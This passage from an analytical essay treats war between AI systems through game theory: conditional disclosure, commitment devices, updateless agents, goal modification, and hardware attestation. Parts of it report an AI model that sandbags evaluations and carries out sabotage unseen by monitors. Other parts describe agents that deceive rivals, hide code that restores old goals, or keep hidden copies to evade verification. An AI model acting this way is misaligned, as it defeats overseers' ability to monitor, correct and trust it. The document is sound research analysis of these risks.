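DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that this construction can support any achievable outcome that gives each type at least what it could secure against opponents who tell it nothing and try to punish it. Forges' second condition is no longer needed, because a weak side can no longer pass itself off as strong. In the standard model of war, some peaceful outcome always meets the remaining condition, because once both types are known there is a settlement that each side prefers to fighting.

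The theorem relies on strong assumptions:

- Each device can recognise the other and controls everything its owner does afterwards, including any attack on a weak point.
- Disclosure cannot be false.
- The sides start from the same beliefs about how likely each type is.
- They can consult a source of randomness that both trust.
- They submit their devices simultaneously, so neither can bind itself first and leave the other to give way, as in a commitment race.

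Even then, the theorem shows only that peace is an equilibrium. The devices must match, so the sides need to have settled on the same terms, and a war in which both refuse to cooperate can also be an equilibrium. DiGiovanni and Clifton offer their framework as an ideal standard and say that neither present-day AI systems nor human institutions have the abilities it requires.

If A can prove its strength while hiding its weak point, ordinary disclosure is safe and conditional disclosure is unnecessary. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) argue that disclosure can also fail when it is costly or when others are unsure whether a party can prove anything. They make this argument in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, an earlier version of the work, in response to the suspicion that parties able to prove what they know will usually do so.

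The example with weak points counts against reducing war to either commitment problems or information problems alone. The ability to commit is not enough to prevent war in the example because a weak side can imitate a strong one, and the ability to disclose is not enough because the other side could exploit what it learns. On Fearon's account, Saddam Hussein faced this problem with disclosure before the Iraq war.

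### Putting the devices into code

The devices in the theorem cooperate only with devices that exactly match the ones specified in advance, so they are as fragile as Tennenholtz's identical programs. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore adapt Oesterheld's simulation method. Their program checks whether the other programs would disclose their types and play their part in the agreement, and does the same if they would. With a small probability, it discloses or cooperates without completing these checks, which keeps the simulations from running forever.

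This again allows a small amount of exploitation. If the highest possible payoff is 100 and the program stops checking 1 per cent of the time, their formula limits the gain from deviating to about 2. If it stops checking 0.1 per cent of the time, the limit is about 0.2. The design also prevents a program from detecting how deep it is in the chain of simulations, because a program that could detect it was in a simulation could cooperate there and attack in reality.

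Two practical difficulties remain. A side has to prove that the code it shows is the code that governs its behaviour. It also has to show that code without revealing its private information, because anyone who reads an agent's whole program may also be able to learn its strength and weak points.

DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for an agent's strategy separate from its private data, so that the agent can show one without the other. Alternatively, each agent could put a copy of itself in a secure box, where the copies can inspect each other completely but can't act on the outside world. The copies report only what the agents' devices would do and disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything that another agent's device has withheld, the box deletes its contents.

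Cryptography might serve the same purpose as the box. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result without revealing their inputs to each other, and researchers have already applied it to machine learning. The box or its cryptographic equivalent would address the second difficulty better than the first, because B would still need evidence that the A outside the box runs the same code as the copy inside, and that no other system controls A's weapons.

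### Agents that follow an earlier policy

The sides would not need disclosure if they could commit to an equal split before learning their strength. Without that commitment, a side that learns it is strong would rather fight for an expected 56 than accept 50.

An updateless agent would accept the 50. It follows the policy that would have looked best before it received its private information, even when that information makes another action look better. It keeps to this policy because of how it makes decisions, without the treaty and court that an ordinary agent needs, so it may not matter that nobody signed a treaty in time.

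But an updateless agent should not accept an equal split from every opponent. Suppose A always accepts an equal split, while B accepts when it is weak and fights when it is strong. They go to war half the time, and on average A gets 37 and B gets 53. Under the best arbitrator, A would have expected about 46.7. A does better to accept an equal split only from an opponent that follows the same policy. A must therefore be able to verify how B makes decisions, which again requires some form of disclosure.

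It is also unclear which earlier point of view the agent should adopt. If A's developers knew they were building a strong system, A may never have been unsure of its strength. A could still reason as if it were unsure, but B would have to make compatible assumptions. If each side assumes that it had a 90 per cent chance of being strong and its opponent had an even chance, each wants at least 52.8, and no split of 100 satisfies both.

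An updateless A, which follows its earlier policy, may also carry out a threat that hurts both sides if threatening B would have looked advantageous in advance. The same trait that lets A keep a promise it would gain by breaking can therefore commit it to a demand incompatible with B's.

### Agents that change their own goals

An AI system might also bind itself by changing what it wants. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) name three conditions under which an AGI would usually have reason to do this. It must expect that adopting new goals would serve its old ones better, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to at least partly observe its goals.

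In the earlier example of preventive war, once A is strong, fighting is worth 3.2 more to it than keeping its promise to B. Suppose A gives itself an aversion to breaking the promise, strong enough to outweigh this difference, and B can see this. B then no longer has a reason to attack. Judged by its original goals, A gets 8 instead of the 4.8 it could expect from war this year.

An agent that modified its goals before learning its own strength would achieve the effect of ex ante commitment. For example, it could make itself averse to rejecting an equal split if its opponent did the same. An agent that already knows it is strong has no reason to adopt that aversion. Goal modification therefore depends on timing in a way that updateless decision-making does not.

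Two agents could also merge their goals. Miller and colleagues imagine one AGI that wants only paperclips and another that wants only thumbtacks. If both change their goals to give paperclips and thumbtacks equal weight, they have nothing to fight over and no reason to hide their strength from each other. But the weights are a kind of settlement. If the paperclip maximiser privately knows that it would win a war, it may refuse equal weights for the same reason that a strong A refuses an equal split.

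Miller and colleagues also explain why an agent might not want to make itself honest. Suppose an AGI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows it is weak will destroy it, one who knows it is strong will leave, and one who is unsure will only raid the fields. If the AGI can lie, the attacker ignores what it says and raids the fields. If it cannot lie, it will say so when the castle is strong, so the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak. If the castle is worth 100 to the AGI and a raid does 10 in damage, the AGI gets 90 if it can lie and 50 on average if it cannot.

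Others may not believe that a change of goals is permanent. An AGI could hide code that later restores its old goals, and even the changed AGI might not know about the code. Miller and colleagues expect agents to spend resources guarding against this, which makes the commitment less valuable. The ability to change goals can also weaken reputation as a reason to keep promises, because an agent that had broken its word could win back trust by visibly changing its goals again. Agents can also use this ability to make threats or adopt incompatible demands. For example, two agents could each change their goals so that they find it intolerable to receive less than 80 per cent of a prize.

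### Language models that read programs

Language models may be a more flexible way to interpret another agent's code than exact matching or formal proof. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters of an opponent's program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well they can do this in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*.

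The researchers took 239 programs for playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They asked each model to predict from the code whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. In one version of the test, they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, so that the models couldn't recognise a famous strategy by its name.

| Model | Accuracy on original code | Accuracy with names replaced |
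|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, with step-by-step reasoning | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, with step-by-step reasoning | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2% | 41.5% |

These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better. But even 88 per cent accuracy, the highest in the study, could leave a serious risk of war. Suppose that A and B in the first-strike example each hold back if they judge the other's program peaceful, and each independently misjudges the other's program 12 per cent of the time. Neither side would gain by submitting a program that always attacks, so the peaceful programs would remain an equilibrium. Yet at least one side would attack in about 23 per cent of encounters.

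Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play a game against each other. In each of ten stages, the agents submitted programs that played ten rounds. Before writing the next program, each agent could read its opponent's last one. The researchers repeated all ten stages ten times for each pairing. They told some agents only to maximise their score, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive when it helped.

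The deceptive agents attempted the most exploitation but did not do substantially better than their opponents. All three kinds of agent generally scored highest when paired with a cooperative one. The researchers then used the average scores to calculate which kinds would spread if successful agents were imitated. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. In a second game, where players moved around a grid collecting coins and could harm each other by taking the wrong ones, agents that simply maximised their score took over.

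The results are weaker evidence about program equilibrium than the design suggests. Each program played ten rounds against its opponent, so it could reward and punish past moves without reading any code. The programs relied less on reading each other's code after the first stage, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma the agents settled on simple variants of tit for tat. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also mention an earlier experiment in which mutually transparent agents trained by reinforcement learning did not settle on cooperation.

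Their agents had no private information about strength either, so the experiment did not test conditional disclosure. Each agent knew the payoffs and could read the other's last program in full, so the setting was closer to that of Kalai and colleagues than to that of DiGiovanni and Clifton.

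## Which single capability would most reduce war between AI systems

The agents in those experiments could both bind themselves to a program and read each other's programs, so it is hard to tell which ability mattered more. To compare them, suppose that two AI systems, A and B, each know their own strength and can talk, but cannot prove what they say or hold each other to an agreement. The candidate capabilities are interim commitment (binding agreements they sign now), ex ante commitment (binding agreements they could have signed before either knew its strength), verifiable disclosure, and a trusted mediator who hears each side in confidence but cannot enforce anything.

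### Four capabilities and five causes of war

The table adds one capability at a time. "Removed" means the sides can reach a peace that neither would gain by leaving, though they may still fail to.

| Cause of war | Interim commitment | Ex ante commitment | Verifiable disclosure | Confidential mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting power | Removed | Removed | Unchanged or reduced | Unchanged |
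| Indivisible stakes | Removed | Removed | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Private strength | Unchanged or reduced | Removed | Removed or unchanged | Reduced |
| Ratchet effect | Reduced | Removed | Removed or unchanged | Unchanged |
| Incompatible demands | Removed or worsened | Removed or worsened | Reduced or worsened | Unchanged or reduced |

These entries follow from the models in earlier sections, and nobody has tested them on AI systems. Several depend on details.

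Disclosure helps only if the shift in power would come from a secret build-up, because A can show B that it has no such programme. It does nothing about a shift that both sides can already see coming.

When B doesn't know how strong its opponent is, a court doesn't stop B from making a low offer and risking war. Binding rulings still help in some cases, and a mediator can work as well as binding rulings if everyone tells the truth, though players in laboratory experiments often lied. Disclosing strength prevents the war unless the proof also exposes a weak point.

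The ratchet effect is harder to classify. Neither a weak rebel group nor a strong one gains by volunteering proof of its strength, though if strong groups did so anyway, the fighting would stop at the weak group's expense. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses parties like these, which prefer to keep the other side uninformed, and finds that in some equilibria being able to disclose evidence leaves them worse off than having none. A mediator who only gives advice probably can't help, because settling early reveals that a group is weak.

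The ability to commit can make war over incompatible demands less likely or more likely. If A and B jointly bind themselves to make no irrevocable demands, this cause of war disappears. But a system that can rewrite its own code can bind itself without the other side's consent. In the earlier game, each side could try to commit to a demand for 70. Attempts succeeded half the time, so war broke out in a quarter of cases. If attempts succeeded 90 per cent of the time, both sides would still try, and war would break out in 81 per cent of cases.

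Disclosure lets the slower side see a demand in time to concede, but it also makes being first more valuable. If attempts to commit to a demand always succeed, a mediator can help by tossing a coin and telling one side to make its demand and the other to concede, since neither gains by disobeying. If attempts often fail, as in the original game, each side does better by trying to commit regardless of what the mediator advises.

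Ex ante commitment does best in the table, but it requires a suitable moment as well as a capability. AI development might offer one, because developers may not know how capable a new system will be before its training run ends. Two developers could sign an agreement while both were still unsure, but they would then need some way to hold the stronger system to it.

The choice between interim commitment and disclosure depends on how common each kind of dispute is. In the standard province example, a known shift in power makes war certain. In the standard encounter example, each side is equally likely to be strong or weak. Interim commitment prevents every war over the province, but a third of encounters still end in war. Safe disclosure prevents war in every encounter but never over the province. On these figures, interim commitment prevents more war if over a quarter of disputes are about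 shifting power. Other examples would give a different threshold.

### What would survive perfect commitment and disclosure

Clifton and colleagues ask why AGIs would ever fight if they were very good at both commitment and disclosure. They imagine, for example, AGIs that let a rival inspect copies of themselves, or that jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. To find the causes of conflict that would remain, they classify the ways agents that maximise expected utility can end up with an outcome that all of them like less than some alternative.

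| Source of costly conflict | Would commitment and disclosure together remove it? |
|---|---|
| Private information that an agent cannot or will not disclose | Yes |
| Inability to commit to a cooperative outcome | Yes |
| Indivisible stakes and no way to randomise | Yes, if the agents can also draw lots |
| Agents settle on a bad equilibrium although a better one exists | No |
| Agents miscoordinate, for example through incompatible commitments | No |
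| An agent fears that its counterpart punishes cooperation | No |

Their informal argument that this list is complete starts with games of complete information. If the players can make conditional commitments and randomise together, the commitment folk theorem guarantees that an efficient equilibrium exists. A complete-information game without an efficient equilibrium must therefore lack conditional commitment or joint randomisation. Private information can also rule out an efficient equilibrium, but only if the agents don't disclose it, because one always exists when agents can make both commitment and disclosure conditional. The last three rows cover cases where a good equilibrium exists but the agents don't reach it.

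In their main text, Clifton and colleagues explain war over a holy site as Powell does: the loser of a lottery for the site would still be free to fight. Their full classification differs from his by listing indivisibility separately, for agents that can commit but have no way to draw lots. Drawing lots seems a minor obstacle for software, because each device could carry its own random number.

The list also doesn't obviously cover two agents that started with different beliefs about who would win. The folk theorem assumes that both players know the payoffs, and neither agent has private information to disclose.

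Clifton and colleagues consider the fourth and sixth sources unlikely. The sixth would matter only if an agent suspected that its rival punished cooperative programs but spared hostile ones, and therefore submitted a program that always attacks. They take miscoordination much more seriously, because agents must sometimes commit while unsure what others have committed to, no matter how credible they are or how much they can disclose.

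One proposed partial remedy is for agents to adopt a second set of commitments about how to bargain if the first set clashes, a third in case the second clashes, and so on. Another proposal is to give an AI a surrogate goal, so that it responds to a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, exactly as it would to a threat against what its overseers value. A rival that carried out the harmless threat would do little damage.

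Preferences are a separate problem, because the classification covers only conflicts that every agent would rather have avoided. An agent might want to harm its opponent for its own sake, or prefer endless punishment to any settlement but its favourite. Clifton and colleagues think such extreme preferences unlikely, but milder versions also make peace harder. In the opening example, war is worth 48 to A and 32 to B, which leaves a bargaining range of 20. Suppose each side also counts every point the other receives as a loss of half a point to itself. A then needs about 54.7 to accept a settlement and B about 38.7, so the range shrinks to less than 7. If each counted the other's points as a full loss, A would need 58 and B 42, and no split would leave both better off than war.

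AI training could produce preferences like these. If developers select the agents that score highest relative to their opponents, an agent can improve its ranking by giving up points to make its opponent lose more. Better commitment and disclosure would not correct these preferences, but a different training environment might.

Clifton and colleagues also warn that partial progress may do harm. Even if perfect commitment and disclosure would eliminate the first two sources of conflict, a modest increase in credibility could encourage agents to make more threats and carry out more of them. So they don't conclude that developers should simply make AI systems better at commitment.

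### The argument for commitment

The main reason to favour the ability to make binding commitments is that AI capabilities may change quickly. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large shifts in power: AI performance tends to improve with more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems may help to improve AI systems, so that each advance speeds up the next. A dispute may also be about power itself, such as whether an AI may improve itself. Any concession in such a dispute changes the balance of power in later negotiations.

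Goldstein writes about conflict between AI and humanity, and expects one side to grow much faster than the other. If two AI systems improved at the same rate, the balance of power between them would not shift. But they are unlikely to make sudden advances at the same time, and self-improvement could turn a small lead into a large one. By Powell's inequality, a large enough jump in relative power makes war certain unless there is a binding promise, however much each side knows about the other.

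Disclosure may also be unsafe without commitment. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring must reveal enough to show compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks applied this argument to AI, warning that access which reassures a rival can also expose weaknesses the rival could exploit in a later war. It added that some arms control agreements depend on both sides accepting rough parity, which may be harder in a race that could give the winner a lasting monopoly.

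Better monitoring technology doesn't necessarily solve this problem. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that a tool that collects more evidence of compliance may also collect more military secrets. A binding promise not to exploit those secrets would make inspection acceptable.

### The argument for disclosure

Private information about strength can cause war even when every agreement is binding. Goldstein gives several reasons why an AI's strength may be unusually hard to judge. Scores on tests of AI ability don't translate into chances of victory. There is no record of earlier wars to learn from. Developers understand little of how their systems reach decisions, and a system may behave unpredictably in situations unlike its training.

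Not all of these difficulties call for disclosure. If A cannot measure its own strength either, it has nothing private to reveal, and two equally unsure sides can still agree on the odds. Goldstein expects AI systems and humans to disagree anyway, partly because they may analyse the same evidence differently. Two AI systems with similar designs might disagree less. Disclosure matters most when a system knows much more about itself than its rival does, for example because it has run tests the rival has not seen.

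The other argument for disclosure is that a commitment nobody can verify has little effect. In the province example, A's chance of winning will rise from 0.3 to 0.7. Suppose A has made itself unable to break a promise to pay B 0.6 a year, but B cannot confirm this. A system still free to break the promise would make the same promise.

If the promise is real, it is worth 12 to B. If not, B gets 0.6 this year and then whatever a stronger A cannot take by force, worth at most 8.96 in total. War now is worth 11.2, so B attacks unless it is at least 74 per cent sure the promise is real.

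A can offset some of this doubt by offering more. If it promised 0.75 a year, B would need to be only about 35 per cent sure. But A would then keep 5, barely more than the 4.8 it expects from war. Verification would let the two sides settle on better terms for A. A system that had bound itself but could not prove it might still be attacked.

### Whether the two can be separated

Conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that this may be impractical. Disclosure also depends on commitment when the recipient could misuse what it learns. DiGiovanni and Clifton discuss an earlier design by Peters and Szentes in which commitment devices disclose their owners' private information unconditionally. Even a side that refuses to cooperate learns this information and can exploit it, so the design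 supports fewer outcomes than one that withholds information from a side that breaks the agreement.

In simpler cases, disclosure and commitment don't require each other. A could demonstrate its strength without revealing a weak point or needing a promise from B. It could also bind itself without revealing how strong it is, by depositing something valuable with a third party that would give it to B if A broke the agreement. Disclosure can sometimes even replace a particular kind of commitment. In the model in *From Design to Disclosure*, a party with hard evidence can do as well without committing in advance to how much it will reveal, although it may end up in a worse equilibrium.

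Disclosure and credible commitment both depend on evidence that the other side can check. When A discloses its strength, the evidence is about what A can do, but when A makes a promise, B needs evidence of what A will do, including after A becomes stronger.

The single capability that would most reduce war between AI systems is probably selective proof, the ability to prove a chosen fact about themselves, including a rule they will follow, without revealing anything else. A strong system could show its strength while hiding its weak points. It could also prove to a rival that its code contains a binding rule, which may be much harder for software than adopting the rule, a fairly easy step.

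This answer assumes that the system can bind itself. If its developers can freely rewrite it, or it can rewrite itself, a rival learns little about next year's rule from proof of the present one, and interim commitment is the more urgent need. Selective proof could also intensify a race to commit, because it would make a visible, irrevocable demand more effective.

### Proving which program is running

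Suppose B has inspected a peaceful program and wants to know that A is really running it. The closest existing tool is remote attestation, which *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes for AI agents:

1. A protected part of the computer chip measures the software that A has loaded, producing a short fingerprint.
2. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that nobody can extract from it.
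3. B checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it inspected.

B can then detect a modified program without direct access to A's machine. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses this kind of attestation to show that an agent is running the expected program. Attestation takes much less computation than a full mathematical proof of what the program computed.

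But the method requires trust in whoever made the chip and whoever has physical control of it. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), designers have favoured speed over resistance to physical attack, so customers must rely on cloud companies to guard the machines. That may be reasonable for those customers, but in a dispute between A and B, the chips may be controlled by A's side, which has the strongest motive to tamper with them.

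Scale is another limit. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), the technology was better suited to checking a single AI chip than to verifying a full training run for a leading model, which uses many chips at once. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found that none of four large AI and cloud providers offered attestation through the interface customers use to query its models. Ansari thinks providers could add it within two or three years, since the obstacle is their choice of products, not a lack of technology.

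A zero-knowledge proof comes closer to selective proof because it can show that a particular model produced an output from a particular input while keeping the model and the input secret. Researchers have done this for small models, but Ansari reports that doing it for the largest models would take far more time and computing power than is commercially practical.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares less demanding methods. Several providers can repeat the same computation and settle any disagreement through a referee, which works if at least one provider is honest. Other methods check the model's internal activity for telltale patterns and give only statistical assurance. That may be enough, since B needed only 74 per cent confidence in the province example. But a test that is usually right may be much less reliable against a rival that has studied how to fool it.

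Even a genuine program may be hard for B to interpret. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that a neural network's commitments may be implicit in its parameters, so systems trained by different developers may be unable to understand each other's unless the developers coordinate. Attestation would let B verify that it had the right file, but not what the file would lead A to do.

### Hidden copies

A could also show B a peaceful program while another copy, running elsewhere, controls A's weapons. Some secure hardware can prevent cloning. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a system called TALOS that ties each running application to a single identity and blocks copies made from inside the system. But it can't rule out a copy that A kept from before it entered.

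To rule out hidden copies, B would need to know about all the computers that A could use. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide this kind of work between states into checking declared uses of AI chips and looking for undeclared ones. They describe six largely independent sources of evidence:

- security features inside AI chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
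- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

According to the study, states could eventually become confident in such checks, but a determined state could probably evade the first three until research advances. The other three need less new technology, but they depend on people who know what is happening and might reveal it, so they would be less useful if AI systems ran their own data centres. The study covers only activities that use thousands of chips for several months, so a copy that needed fewer could escape notice.

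Inspectors could check a declared computation by running it again. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scheme in which a data centre that both sides trust would repeat the work and report only whether the results matched. But the data centre would need access to the code, which a government might come to guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons.

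### Predicting what a system will do

Developers can learn something about a system's intentions from its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. This evidence has recently become less reliable in at least one leading model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT‑6 Astra, released on 3 September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information.

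In tests where OpenAI largely told the model to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks that the monitors missed. OpenAI found no evidence of secret messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. The company concludes that developers need ways to audit a model that don't rely on its chain of thought. Rivals have a further reason for concern, because they could not assume that A's developers had told A to be honest with them.

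Even if AI systems can underperform undetected, a strong one can still prove its strength by completing a hard task that a weak one would fail. But a system that has promised to stay weak can't prove that it has done so by failing, because a strong system could fail on purpose. Hidden copies create the same asymmetry, since one demonstration can prove that a capability exists, but ruling it out means checking everywhere it could be. Current methods are therefore better suited to wars caused by private information about strength than to preventive wars, where the rising side needs to prove that it is not growing stronger.

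An outside party would usually see less than the developer does. Ansari reports that OpenAI gives customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, while Anthropic can provide fuller reasoning. Future designs may reveal less. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, alarmed several safety experts. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the method further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Kokotajlo, who described the commitment races problem, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping models' reasoning readable.

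Ansari also rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI systems in use. Some commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them, though it may not be complete or secure. Ansari judged none adequate against a highly capable state that ran the system and wanted to cheat. An AI system at war would probably be at least as determined to deceive its opponent. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement, although a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

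### Pressure to act before the tools exist

Clifton and colleagues allow that advanced AGIs might solve many of these problems, but give three reasons they might not. Early systems may be able to start a destructive war before they can design transparent successors or understand a rival's code. Some systems may be so complex that the only way to learn how willing they are to fight is to run simulations that take a lot of computation. And a system that stops to make itself transparent may fall behind one that doesn't.

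The last danger can exist even when transparency would guarantee peace. Suppose A and B are equally strong and dispute a prize worth 100. War would destroy 20 of it, so each expects 40 from fighting. If A spends a year making itself transparent while B builds weapons, A's chance of winning a war falls from 50 to 35 per cent. If they then divided the prize peacefully in proportion to their strength, A would get 35, so it would do better to stay opaque and fight now for an expected 40.

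If both spent the year on transparency, neither would fall behind, and each could keep 50. But they would have to agree before either could check whether the other was building weapons instead.
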